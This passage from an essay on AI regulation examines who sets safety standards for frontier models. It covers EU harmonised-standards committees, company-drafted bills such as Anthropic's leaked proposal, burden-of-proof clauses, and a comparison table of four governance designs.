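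Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would allow regulation before anyone has written detailed rules. The company would still write the first draft of its safety argument, but a public official would decide whether it was reasonable. The test is as vague as the one New York's governor rejected, and a secretary without technical staff might struggle to apply it.

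Under European law, legislators set essential requirements, and the European Commission then asks private standards organisations to turn them into technical detail. For the AI Act, a joint committee of the two main organisations, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. National standards bodies send experts to the committee, comment on drafts and vote. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, it becomes a "harmonised standard". A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, though public authorities can still investigate.

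This was supposed to combine public goals with private expertise, but the committee has been slow. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In November 2025, it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, partly because the standards were still unfinished. The Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations fail or take too long.

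Employers pay for most participants' time, and large companies can best afford to. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the joint committee's members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The committee still satisfies the formal idea of consensus better than any company framework does, because it has to address objections from outsiders. But a small charity that can't send anyone to two years of meetings can make little use of the right to object.

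The committee's work has mostly concerned high-risk uses. For frontier models, the code of practice stands in for a harmonised standard until one exists, which gives companies a reason to care who drafts its replacement. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September 2026 for industry-led safety rules in Europe alongside government oversight.

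### When a company drafts the law

AI companies now also write proposals for laws. Amodei's approach is in some ways stricter than Hassabis's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's broker regulator with the equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that Amodei prefers, which could block a model from the first day. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argued that political institutions were moving far too slowly. According to Coin Insider, he proposed mandatory outside audits for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release that didn't meet high standards.

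The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress was more cautious. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

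The clause about courts shows how much a drafter can decide in a few words. If judges took it to mean that a catastrophe must be more likely than not, the government could block a model only when the chance of catastrophe exceeded 50%. That is the limit the invented company would choose if it considered only its own money, and it is fifty times the limit society would want. Judges might well read the clause more generously, especially with thousands of lives at stake. But in aviation, the manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it will crash.

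Amodei's next outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), went further than the bill in some respects. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block risky training as well as releases. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He may be right if he means that rules can favour firms able to afford them, but the plan would also burden Anthropic, because officials could stop its training.

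OpenAI has asked for standards that apply across companies and countries. Stan reports that Altman called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council in September, and that OpenAI wants Washington to lead a global effort on AI systems that improve themselves. A shared threshold for the danger from such systems would be valuable, but it would also benefit whichever company persuaded the others to adopt its definition.

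The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI proposal specified how federal law would override state laws (preemption) far more fully than it specified thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Policymakers would have to work out much of the rest. They could do this well, but states might lose their powers before anything replaced them.

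When a company drafts a law, whether it also writes the standard depends mostly on who the law allows to make the five choices. California's legislators passed their own bill but let developers set the thresholds, so developers still write the part of the standard that matters. If Congress enacted a company's draft word for word, and that draft gave an agency the power to set thresholds, test models and change the rules, the agency would control the standard, not the company.

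A drafter can keep some of that control through the burden of proof, the definitions and the clauses on state law, which few people outside Congress read. A legislator with two staff members working on technology may well accept them. To prevent this, other people need to see the draft early and have the time and expertise to propose changes. Soon after Anthropic's bill became public, the company promised to rewrite a clause. Critics would have had much less chance to object if the bill had stayed confidential.

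Companies can also influence a law by withholding their support. In October, Newsquawk, a news service for investors, relayed a Punchbowl report that three senators had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The report relies on anonymous sources, and Anthropic may have been asking for a stronger bill. Even so, if the report is accurate, senators from both parties were waiting for a company's consent to the rules that would govern it.

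The table shows who would hold each of the author's five choices under the four designs, and how companies could regain influence over them.

| | Supervised industry body | Independent board with a regulator | Licensed private regulators | Public rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers count | The body, subject to its supervisor | The board, within limits set by law | The government for Hadfield and Clark; largely the private bodies for Ball | Legislators and the agency |
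| Where the threshold lies | Unsettled in Hassabis's plan; probably the body | The board, after public comment | The government for Hadfield and Clark; each private body for Ball | The agency in the United States; in Europe, legislators in outline and a committee in detail |
| How to measure it | The body, at first in consultation with companies | The board | Each private regulator | The agency, or the European committee |
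| Who decides whether a model has met it | The body's testers | The company first, then its auditor and the regulator | The private regulator the company has chosen | The agency; in Europe often the company first, subject to investigation |
| How the text may change | The body proposes and the supervisor approves | The board votes; the regulator or legislators can overrule it | Each regulator revises its own rules; the government can revoke its licence | A new round of comments, or a new committee vote and the Commission's acceptance |
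| Where capture could enter | Fees, board seats, access to models, a supervisor that knows too little | Pressure through legislators; a shortage of independent members | Companies choosing the mildest regulator | One-sided comments and committees, thin staffing, laws that companies draft |
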